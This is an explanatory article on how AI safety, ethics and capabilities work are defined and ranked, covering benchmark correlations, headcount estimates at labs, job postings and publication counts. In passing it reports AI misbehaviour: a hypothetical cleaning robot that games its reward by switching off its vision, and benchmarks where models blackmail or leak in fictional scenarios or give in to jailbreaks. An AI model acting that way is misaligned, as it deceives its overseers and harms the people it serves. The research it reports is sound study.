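# How safety, ethics and capabilities work in AI are divided and ranked

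## What counts as capabilities, safety and ethics work

Work on artificial intelligence (AI) falls into three broad kinds. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply, for example by designing a new model or cutting the cost of each answer. AI safety is work meant to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially from advanced systems. It includes alignment, which is work to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI ethics is work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems, such as a lending model that rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Companies usually call the teams that apply ethics principles to products "responsible AI" teams. All three kinds of work are done in universities, non-profit organisations and frontier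 labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models.

Researchers disagree about where safety ends and ethics begins. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three definitions of safety. The broadest covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes much of AI ethics, such as work on bias and privacy, but not work on whether an institution may legitimately hand a decision to a machine. A narrower definition, common among safety researchers, covers only or mainly catastrophic risks from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. It leaves out philosophical arguments about the goals of advanced AI and proposals to license large training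 runs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest definition, arguing that it explains what the central examples of safety research have in common and discourages funders and policymakers from overlooking useful work on social harms.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to help sort 69,290 conference papers. They defined safety narrowly, limiting it to highly capable systems and to risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because frontier labs use that definition in their policies to determine which risks require action. They placed social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, and they acknowledged that this rule determines some of their findings in advance. Their ethics labels closely matched those in an earlier classification of overlapping conferences, but their safety category was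 smaller because the earlier one included robustness and explainability.

### How safety and ethics became separate fields

Worry about losing control of machines is older than either field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people as they grew more efficient. Modern thinking on AI safety starts with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligent system could be benevolent or catastrophic, so alignment research had to come first. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction.

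A community formed around such ideas from the early 2000s. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how it grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2022, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave the community large sums before the exchange went bankrupt. Much of this happened outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem.

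In 2016 six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned part of this concern into a programme for ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents: cases where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

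- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask people about every object it might throw away.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it applies habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

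Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligence to discuss any of this, and they described the groups that did as a separate "futurist community". They also listed fairness, privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related to their five safety problems but separate from them. Under fairness they cited a paper on discrimination in hiring algorithms. They expected fruitful overlap with that research.

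AI ethics began with systems already in use. It drew on older traditions of studying technology and society, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) links its momentum to when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms. Silva and Oduro point to research on discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. The field's two main conferences, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both began in 2018, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and often discuss their newest work in preprints and blog posts.

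The two fields also tend to explain failure differently. In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers point to the social systems and historical inequities that a model reproduces. Yet both study how to understand opaque models and how people can supervise complex systems. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas reject the idea of two opposed camps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) fits neither camp neatly, since it examines three problems from the 2016 list through real-world cases.

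A researcher who proposes a definition of AI safety may have a stake in what it includes. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists separate science from what they consider non-science. In his account, this boundary work helps them gain intellectual authority and career opportunities, deny both to outsiders and protect their research from political interference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see it in arguments about who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding.

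### Tasks, teams, careers and communities

A "division" between capabilities, safety and ethics can mean at least four things. One is a division of tasks, where the activities differ even if one person does several of them in the same week. Amodei, for instance, worked on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, shortly before the 2016 safety paper.

Safety, ethics and capabilities work can also be divided by team. A dedicated team works only on safety or ethics, while embedded staff do safety or ethics work within research or product teams. Outsiders can easily find and count dedicated teams, and executives can easily close them. Embedded staff are closer to the people who build the product, but their safety or ethics work may not appear on any organisation chart.

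A division of careers exists when people train, find jobs and win promotion along separate paths, with little movement between them. A division of communities concerns whose work people read, whom they meet and whom they write papers with. One kind of division can exist without another. For example, a company could dissolve its ethics team and spread the staff across product groups. This would end the division of teams but leave the staff in the same professional community.

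Rank can mean status, authority or pay, which need to be measured separately. Status is the esteem in which peers hold a person or a kind of work. Authority is the recognised right, granted by executives or boards, to make a decision such as delaying a product release. Employers set pay in competition with other employers. A celebrated interpretability researcher might earn as much as any colleague in capabilities but have no say over a release date, while a compliance reviewer whom few researchers could name might have the formal right to stop that release. A single ranking of "how much the company values safety" would misdescribe both people. Departures can't replace the separate measures either, since someone may leave for higher pay or out of frustration at having no authority.

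### When one technique does two jobs

Capabilities, safety and ethics work are defined by their purpose, and training from human feedback shows how this can make work hard to classify. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the method is useful because, for many complex tasks, people can judge a good answer more easily than they can write one. The method made models both better behaved and more useful as products.

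If this work is sorted by intention, a researcher who wants fewer harmful answers is doing safety, and a colleague who wants a more popular assistant is doing capabilities, though both may run the same code. If it is sorted by team name, the label depends on whether the company puts the work in an alignment group or a product group. If it is sorted by effect, it counts as both, because the same result makes a system safer and more capable. The term "dual-purpose research" fits for this reason.

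People who still call the technique safety work have a serious argument. They distinguish what a system can do from how easily people can direct it towards a chosen goal, and they regard alignment as work on how easily it can be directed. The counterargument is that people prefer competent assistants, so training on preferences also rewards competence. Changes in how safety is measured further blur the line between safety and capabilities. Researchers have generally measured safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move towards also counting helpfulness, such as whether the model explains why it cannot comply. Under such a measure, safety includes some of what makes a model useful.

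### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with a measurement in *Safetywashing*, a study largely from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They asked whether scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. The study's title refers to this practice.

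The researchers first collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the first principal component, PC1, which is the weighting of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (B · PC1)*ᵢ*. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, PC1 captured 70.8% of the variation. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the capabilities scores and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on capabilities and safety, and −100% means that the order is reversed.

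| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
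| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attack text | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. These included the two measures of human preference, which supports the view that training from human feedback is partly capabilities work. The result could also depend on the choice of metric. The Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error are both standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but in language models the Brier score correlated with accuracy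 at 95.5% and root-mean-square calibration error at only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues blamed public relations and the pursuit of grants for part of the mislabelling. They also criticised sorting by team name, describing "safety by association", in which work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to be labelled safety by default. They proposed asking whether research improves safety more than it improves other properties, and reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

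*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the findings on the web forum LessWrong, where readers raised objections. One commenter said that newer models are more capable and have probably also received more safety work, so a correlation across models may reflect the history of the industry and be weak evidence about the benchmark. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the negative WMDP figures could turn positive. The commenter added that someone could lower a correlation by choosing models that had received more safety work. Another objected that the paper referred to the "slope" of a benchmark without defining it, when the useful question was how much scores vary between models. In a personal reply, adamk largely accepted both points, writing that the correlations depend on the models and benchmarks chosen and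 work best within one family of models, but remain a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow.

That concession limits the study's use for classifying research. The study tests benchmarks, and a poor benchmark does not prove that the research behind it is capabilities work. A high correlation may just mean that nobody has yet isolated the property safety researchers care about.

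Later studies, many of them on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), have found weaker or less consistent links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its tendency to behave safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks and notes preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own.

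The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 22 models released in 2024–25 and built a capability score from two tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a scale from −1 to 1, that score correlated at 0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). In an enlarged set of about 40 models, the two safety correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is stable. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged near zero, and models of similar capability from different developers had different safety scores. Wang and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, but their results give little support to the idea that models automatically become safer as they become more capable.

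These results are compatible with the 2024 study, which found that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of conduct may not. The later work mostly tests conduct. A benchmark could also be independent of capability and still measure harm poorly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail, ignoring how severe a failure would be.

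### Interpretability, evaluations, moderation and hiring

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. A researcher might want that knowledge to detect deception (safety), to explain a decision to the person it affects (ethics), or to find out why a model fails at arithmetic (capabilities). The purpose may not be clear from the team's name. Classifying interpretability differently would change any count of the field, because it accounts for 761 of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro classified as safety. They put explanations of narrow models in a separate class for reliability. Sorting interpretability work by its effect is not yet practical. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it lacked well-established benchmarks.

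Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Their purpose is plainly protective, and when a safety team runs them, they are also labelled safety work. But measuring a model doesn't change it, so an evaluation reduces risk only if someone with authority responds, perhaps by adding a safeguard or delaying a release. It could also help capabilities work if developers learned from it how to get more out of the model. adamk and colleagues exclude such "diagnostic" tests from their argument, which concerns benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise.

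The protection in content moderation may come entirely from outside the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports perfect scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that came entirely from filters blocking the prompts before they reached either model. Models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Engineers who maintain such a filter do safety work by intention and by effect, but they may work on a platform team that no survey of safety researchers would include. Filters can also do harm. Silva and Oduro cite research in which classifiers for toxic and hateful language disadvantaged speakers of African American English. The researchers framed and published that work as ethics, although it examined a safety measure.

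Bias testing of a hiring model compares how it treats similar applicants from different groups. This is ethics work by intention, and also safety work under the broadest definition of safety. The tester may belong to a responsible AI team or be a data scientist in the product group whose title mentions neither ethics nor safety. Sorting by effect is awkward for anyone who regards bias as marginal to safety, because in the 2024 figures Discrim-Eval was far less tied to capability than MT-Bench was. Tests for discrimination therefore look more distinct from capabilities work than standard tests of alignment with human preferences do. But like a dangerous-capability evaluation, a bias test changes nothing until the employer or developer acts on it.

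### A ten-person group counted three ways

Suppose a frontier lab has a group of ten people. Seven belong to a unit called Alignment: three train models from human feedback, two research interpretability, one evaluates dangerous capabilities, and one is an engineer who makes the unit's training code run faster. Two more engineers are on a platform team, one working on efficiency and the other on content filters. The tenth person works in responsible AI and tests models used for hiring.

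One of the three trainers says the aim is to prevent harmful answers, and the other two say it is to make the assistant more useful. One interpretability researcher is looking for deception, while the other hopes to design better models. The trainers' work raised a preference score that closely tracks capability, and the interpretability work has had no measurable effect so far. The evaluator's findings led the lab to add a safeguard, the filter reduced misuse, and the bias test led to fairer recommendations.

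| People | By intention | By team name | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human-feedback trainers | 1 safety, 2 capabilities | 3 safety | 3 capabilities |
| 2 interpretability researchers | 1 safety, 1 capabilities | 2 safety | 2 unclassified |
| 1 dangerous-capability evaluator | 1 safety | 1 safety | 1 safety |
| 1 content-filter engineer | 1 safety | 1 capabilities | 1 safety |
| 1 hiring-bias tester | 1 ethics | 1 ethics | 1 ethics |
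| 2 efficiency engineers | 2 capabilities | 1 safety, 1 capabilities | 2 capabilities |
| **Safety total** | **4** | **7** | **2** |

The safety count is four, seven or two. If safety covers every harm from AI, it includes the bias tester, and the counts become five, eight and three. They change again if they measure full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work, or part-time work adding up to it) instead of people. If each of the three trainers spent half the week on preventing harmful answers, together they would add 1.5 full-time equivalents to the count by intention, compared with one person in the table. An outsider can usually see only the team names, because learning people's intentions means asking them, and establishing effects means testing the systems they worked on.

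## How many people do each kind of work

Most published counts of AI safety staff come from outsiders, who use company websites, LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Their results depend on what they count as safety work, and two recent estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. Capabilities staff are even harder to count, because published company totals also include sales, legal and office staff. There is no reliable count of people who work on AI ethics.

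### McAleese's count of safety organisations

The most detailed estimate, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), starts from a list of organisations. McAleese searched for AI safety groups with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, then looked at each group's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and the people behind its research. McAleese described the resulting number for each group as an intuitive guess. For large companies, McAleese also worked backwards from published research agendas and included only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

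The total for September 2025 was 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 active technical organisations. A separate table of non-technical organisations, which work on policy, governance and advocacy, had a total of 489. McAleese rounded these totals to 600 and 500. A similar count in 2022 gave 300 and 100.

On this count, most technical safety researchers work outside the frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta together have 90 of the 604 FTEs, or 15%. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest entry, with 50. The rest work at non-profits, start-ups and university groups, many with five people or fewer.

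McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical numbers from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. The fit makes the doubtful assumption that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. DeepMind therefore counts as 30 FTEs from 2010 onwards, and makes up more than half of the field's roughly 50 FTEs in 2015. A commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overcounting staff in the early years makes later growth look slower than it was.

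The same assumption affects recent years. The organisations in the technical table that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, but McAleese estimated 300 at the time. Growth to 604 is 16% a year from the first figure and 26% from the second. The 386 is probably too high, since it includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic only a year after its founding, and the 300 is probably too low, because McAleese's list was shorter in 2022. The actual rate seems likely to be somewhere between the two.

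The fivefold rise in non-technical work is much less believable. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the new table, so much of the rise from 100 probably comes from a more thorough search. McAleese's fitted growth rate for this group is about 30% a year, whereas a fivefold rise in three years would require 71%. McAleese also cited growth in the number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, from 45 to more than 300. But researchers choose those tags themselves, and some may have relabelled work they were already doing.

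### How many people the list leaves out

Several readers thought the totals were too low. One noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that each update adds people who had already been in the field for years. If that is still happening, the reader reasoned, the 2025 count could be 50–100% too low, and the technical field would have 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that the new list did include more organisations, but that the method had changed too. Part of the upward revision came from this change, because the 2022 version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, which gave lower figures for the early years.

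Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where McAleese also posted *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, made a stronger case for an undercount. An academic working on technical safety pointed out that the method counts people who work at AI safety organisations. It misses university researchers who work on safety without using the label, and it may miss Chinese institutes and American programmes that call their work "responsible AI". McAleese accepted the point about labels and said the count would leave out, for example, a self-described language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. Another reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table.

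The non-technical table also includes some overcounting. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre that also covers ethics and the humanities. A staff member there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of highly advanced AI, and suspected a similar problem with the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed at 15 FTEs. Whether these are errors depends on the definition of safety, because the broadest one would include much of the centre's ethics work.

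For technical work, the undercount is probably the larger error, as the academic who raised it thought. The people most likely to be missing are those who do safety research under another name, and they are also the hardest to find by searching for organisations.

### Olson's count of lab staff

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a column by Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson, covers only the companies. Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying numbers a rough estimate. The column is behind a paywall, so the figures here come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news-curation site. According to Mentat, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce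 of more than 11,000. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

Mentat also warns that Olson doesn't disclose the counting method or define "safety". The total could include jobs as different as alignment research, policy work and handling abusive users. The 373 figure is useful as a sign of scale, but it's too poorly documented to be a baseline for measuring change.

The 96.6% of employees who don't work on safety include salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and accountants, so the 3.4% figure isn't the ratio of safety to capabilities work either. If a quarter of the 11,000 employees worked on capabilities, there would be about seven capabilities workers for every safety worker. If half did, there would be about 15. These shares are only illustrations, because nobody has published the actual one.

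### Why OpenAI has 15 safety staff or 200

The two counts differ most over OpenAI, and an older figure helps to explain why. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher described how many employees worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

| Source | Date | Who is included | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---:|
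| Former researcher, in Goldman | August 2024 | Staff focused on AGI safety | 16, down from about 30 |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Governance staff | 10 |
| Olson, according to Mentat | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, not defined | About 200 |

McAleese's count of 15 is close to the former researcher's 16, which suggests that both were counting a small group working on risks from advanced systems. Adding the governance staff McAleese counted brings the total to 25, which leaves about 175 people unaccounted for.

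Growth in the six months between the two counts can explain only a small part of the difference. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, 25 people would become 27 or 28. Even if OpenAI had doubled the group, the counts would still differ by 150 people.

A broader definition could include many more people, such as red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and trust-and-safety staff, who deal with fraud, abuse and other misuse by customers. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), counted 58 open trust-and-safety jobs at OpenAI in May 2026, more than twice McAleese's figure for all the safety and governance staff already there. Anthropic has similar jobs, including for specialists in sensitive fields who stress-test its models before release (Axios, *Help wanted*, 2026). These specialists work on safety, but a count based on research teams and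 publications could easily miss them.

Staff embedded in other teams, such as a product engineer who works full-time on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, might also account for some of the difference. McAleese acknowledged that a company's real total could be significantly higher if many of its employees sometimes work on safety. Someone with access to job titles or company sources would have a better chance of finding these employees.

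These explanations fit OpenAI better than they fit the other labs. If OpenAI had about 200 of Olson's 373, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI had about 170 between them. McAleese's tables give Anthropic and DeepMind 80, including DeepMind's governance staff, and leave out xAI. Olson's count is therefore roughly twice McAleese's for the other labs, but eight times McAleese's for OpenAI. OpenAI may employ more people to deal with misuse because ChatGPT has so many users. McAleese may also have missed more people at OpenAI than elsewhere, particularly if fewer of them publish. Knowing Olson's working definition would help to explain the difference.

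Safety staff were 0.3% or 4.4% of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, depending on which count is used.

### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements indicate which roles companies are adding. In March 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, studied the open roles at leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind, and grouped them by kind of work (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*).

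Research of all kinds made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both was "go-to-market", which covers sales and the technical staff who help customers adopt the product. It made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Jobs helping customers use AI grew from 5% to 11% of open roles at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

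The percentages for research are small partly because the companies were advertising so many other jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own computer chips made up 3% of its list, which implies around 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research. Denain and Hutcheson did not separate safety research from capabilities research, so their figures don't show the ratio between the two. The research figures also leave out some capabilities work, since many of the engineers who build training systems and data centres are counted in other categories.

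Vacancies are also a poor guide to how many people a team already has. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or could have no members yet. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none. A small team that kept losing people would advertise constantly, while a stable team of 100 with no vacancies would not appear in the data. Researchers whom a company approaches privately may never appear either.

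The anonymous website's count gives a rough idea of what a separate safety category might look like. Its 195 go-to-market jobs at OpenAI were 29% of the company's list. Denain and Hutcheson found 28% two months earlier, so the two sources seem to classify sales jobs similarly. The 58 trust-and-safety jobs make up about 9% of the same list. That would be a larger share than all research had in March, but the site has no named author and gives little detail about its categories. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which may provide a better answer.

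Some workers appear in neither the vacancies nor the staff totals. AI companies need many people to label data and judge model answers, including by comparing answers for training from human feedback. xAI advertised 27 such jobs. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated roles for this work at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, and note that other labs tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly.

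### How quickly the totals change

Any percentage based on company size goes out of date quickly. The Information, a technology news site, put Anthropic at 300 employees and OpenAI at 770 in an undated article whose figures fit 2023. By February 2026 Anthropic had roughly 2,000, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The best recent figure is about 5,300 on 30 September, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

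Anthropic therefore grew about 2.7 times in eight months, but the total doesn't show whether its safety staff grew as fast. Olson's 3.4% dates from near the start of this expansion, so the current share may be well above or below it.

OpenAI's total is less certain. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, with the new staff mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Sales staff do not make models more capable, and the research hires could include safety researchers, although Mentat treats the plan as a rush of capabilities hiring. In July, The Information's organisation chart *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026) still gave the total as roughly 4,500. Either hiring had been slower than planned or the chart's figure was out of date.

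Outside data can be much further off. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, a page by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives 464 employees for December 2025, about a tenth of the number reported three months later. The page may cover only one of OpenAI's legal entities, or Revelio may have failed to match most employees to the right employer. Dividing Olson's 200 safety staff by 464 would imply that 43% of OpenAI worked on safety.

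### The missing count of ethics staff

No comparable list exists for AI ethics or responsible AI. The safety counts incidentally include some of this work. McAleese's non-technical table lists the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 FTEs each, alongside groups concerned with human extinction. The table leaves out most university research on fairness, and it was not meant to cover the responsible AI teams of banks, hospitals or software companies.

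The number of dedicated ethicists at OpenAI might be a poor measure of how many people there work on ethics. Chloe Bakalar, previously chief ethicist at Meta, joined the company in August 2025 and left within a year. Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, which reprints a Financial Times report, quotes a person familiar with the role who said that Bakalar was the only dedicated ethicist there and had not been replaced. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that no single person or team owns ethics at the company. The Free Press Journal's *Who is Chloe Bakalar?* reports the company's position that ethics work is embedded in several of the teams that develop its models.

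OpenAI went from one employee with the title "ethicist" to none. Bakalar worked on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI and whether machines might be conscious. The company says people in other jobs do ethics work as part of their roles, but the number is unknown and outsiders can't check the claim. Counting only ethicists may also miss people who test products for bias under other titles.

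It is impossible to say whether ethics staff outnumber safety staff until someone asks a sample of employees at many kinds of organisation how much of their week they spend on fairness, accountability or social harm. Ethics staff may well be more numerous, since ordinary companies that use AI in lending or hiring have a reason to employ them, but this is a guess. Counts of published papers can't settle the question because they leave out company staff who don't publish.

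### Computing power and research done by AI

The amount of research that gets done also depends heavily on computing power, which even an accurate headcount leaves out. Researchers need it to train models and run experiments, and labs now spend far more on it than on staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. For 5,300 employees, that comes to about $1.6 billion a quarter, roughly a sixth of the computing bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, or 20 times its current annual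 spending.

Two teams of the same size can have very unequal computing power. Suppose a lab has 20 alignment researchers and 20 people designing new models, and gives the alignment researchers 2% of its experimental computing power and the designers 50%. A headcount would show an even division. The share of computing power that goes to safety would be a better measure of priorities in this case, but companies have seldom given a figure. The best-known exception is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to alignment. A useful figure would also have to exclude the computing power used to serve customers, which is much of the total and is neither safety nor capabilities research.

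Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how the work is divided. Some safety work, such as planning how a company should respond to a dangerous test result, needs almost none. Training a large model needs an enormous amount, however many people work on it. Work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training from human feedback, is as hard to divide by computing power as by headcount.

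AI models have also begun to do a substantial part of the research themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company relied on ratings by its own models, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, though the researchers' output may have grown more slowly.

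None of these figures separates safety from capabilities, and the balance of work between them could shift with no change in headcount. In a lab with 20 safety researchers and 180 capabilities researchers, safety has 10% of the people. If AI agents double the output of only the capabilities researchers, safety's share of the work falls to about 5%, and if they double the output of only the safety researchers, it rises to about 18%.

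## What publication records show about output and collaboration

Published papers are easier to count than staff, because anyone can look up their titles, authors and affiliations. They also show who works with whom. But frontier labs keep much of their capabilities research secret, and safety researchers often publish on blogs, which most databases of papers leave out.

### Safety's share of AI research

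The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put computer vision at 32% and robotics at 15% for 2017–2022.

Newer tables for 2019–2024 imply that safety's share of AI articles is nearer 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, or 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. The same calculation from ETO's table for all of AI gives roughly 1.85 million articles. Safety makes up about 4.5% of the AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. Part of the rise from 2% may come from changes in how ETO sorts articles into fields, which its *Announcing Updates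 to the Research Almanac* mentions.

A machine-learning classifier identifies safety articles using the broad definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety*. That definition includes robustness, explainability, biased data and methods for making a system meet a given standard of fairness, but excludes arguments about what fairness should mean. The 2–3% therefore includes a good deal of AI ethics, and the share concerned with catastrophic risk is probably much smaller.

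ETO's "top-cited" tables rank safety articles only against other safety articles from the same year and keep the top 10%, so they don't show safety's share of the most-cited AI papers. ETO's averages do allow a comparison with AI articles. In 2018–2023, safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles averaged 16. The gap also exists within countries, so it can't be fully explained by Americans writing a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles and getting more citations in any field. In the newer tables, American safety articles average 48.1 citations, against 33.9 for American AI articles, and safety articles have the higher average in all nine countries that appear in both tables.

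A narrower count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading general conferences on machine learning. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted there from 2019 to mid-2026 by their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety, and put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate classes. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. This is well above ETO's figure despite the narrower definition of safety. ETO's total covers applied AI research of every kind, including nearly 200,000 articles on medicine.

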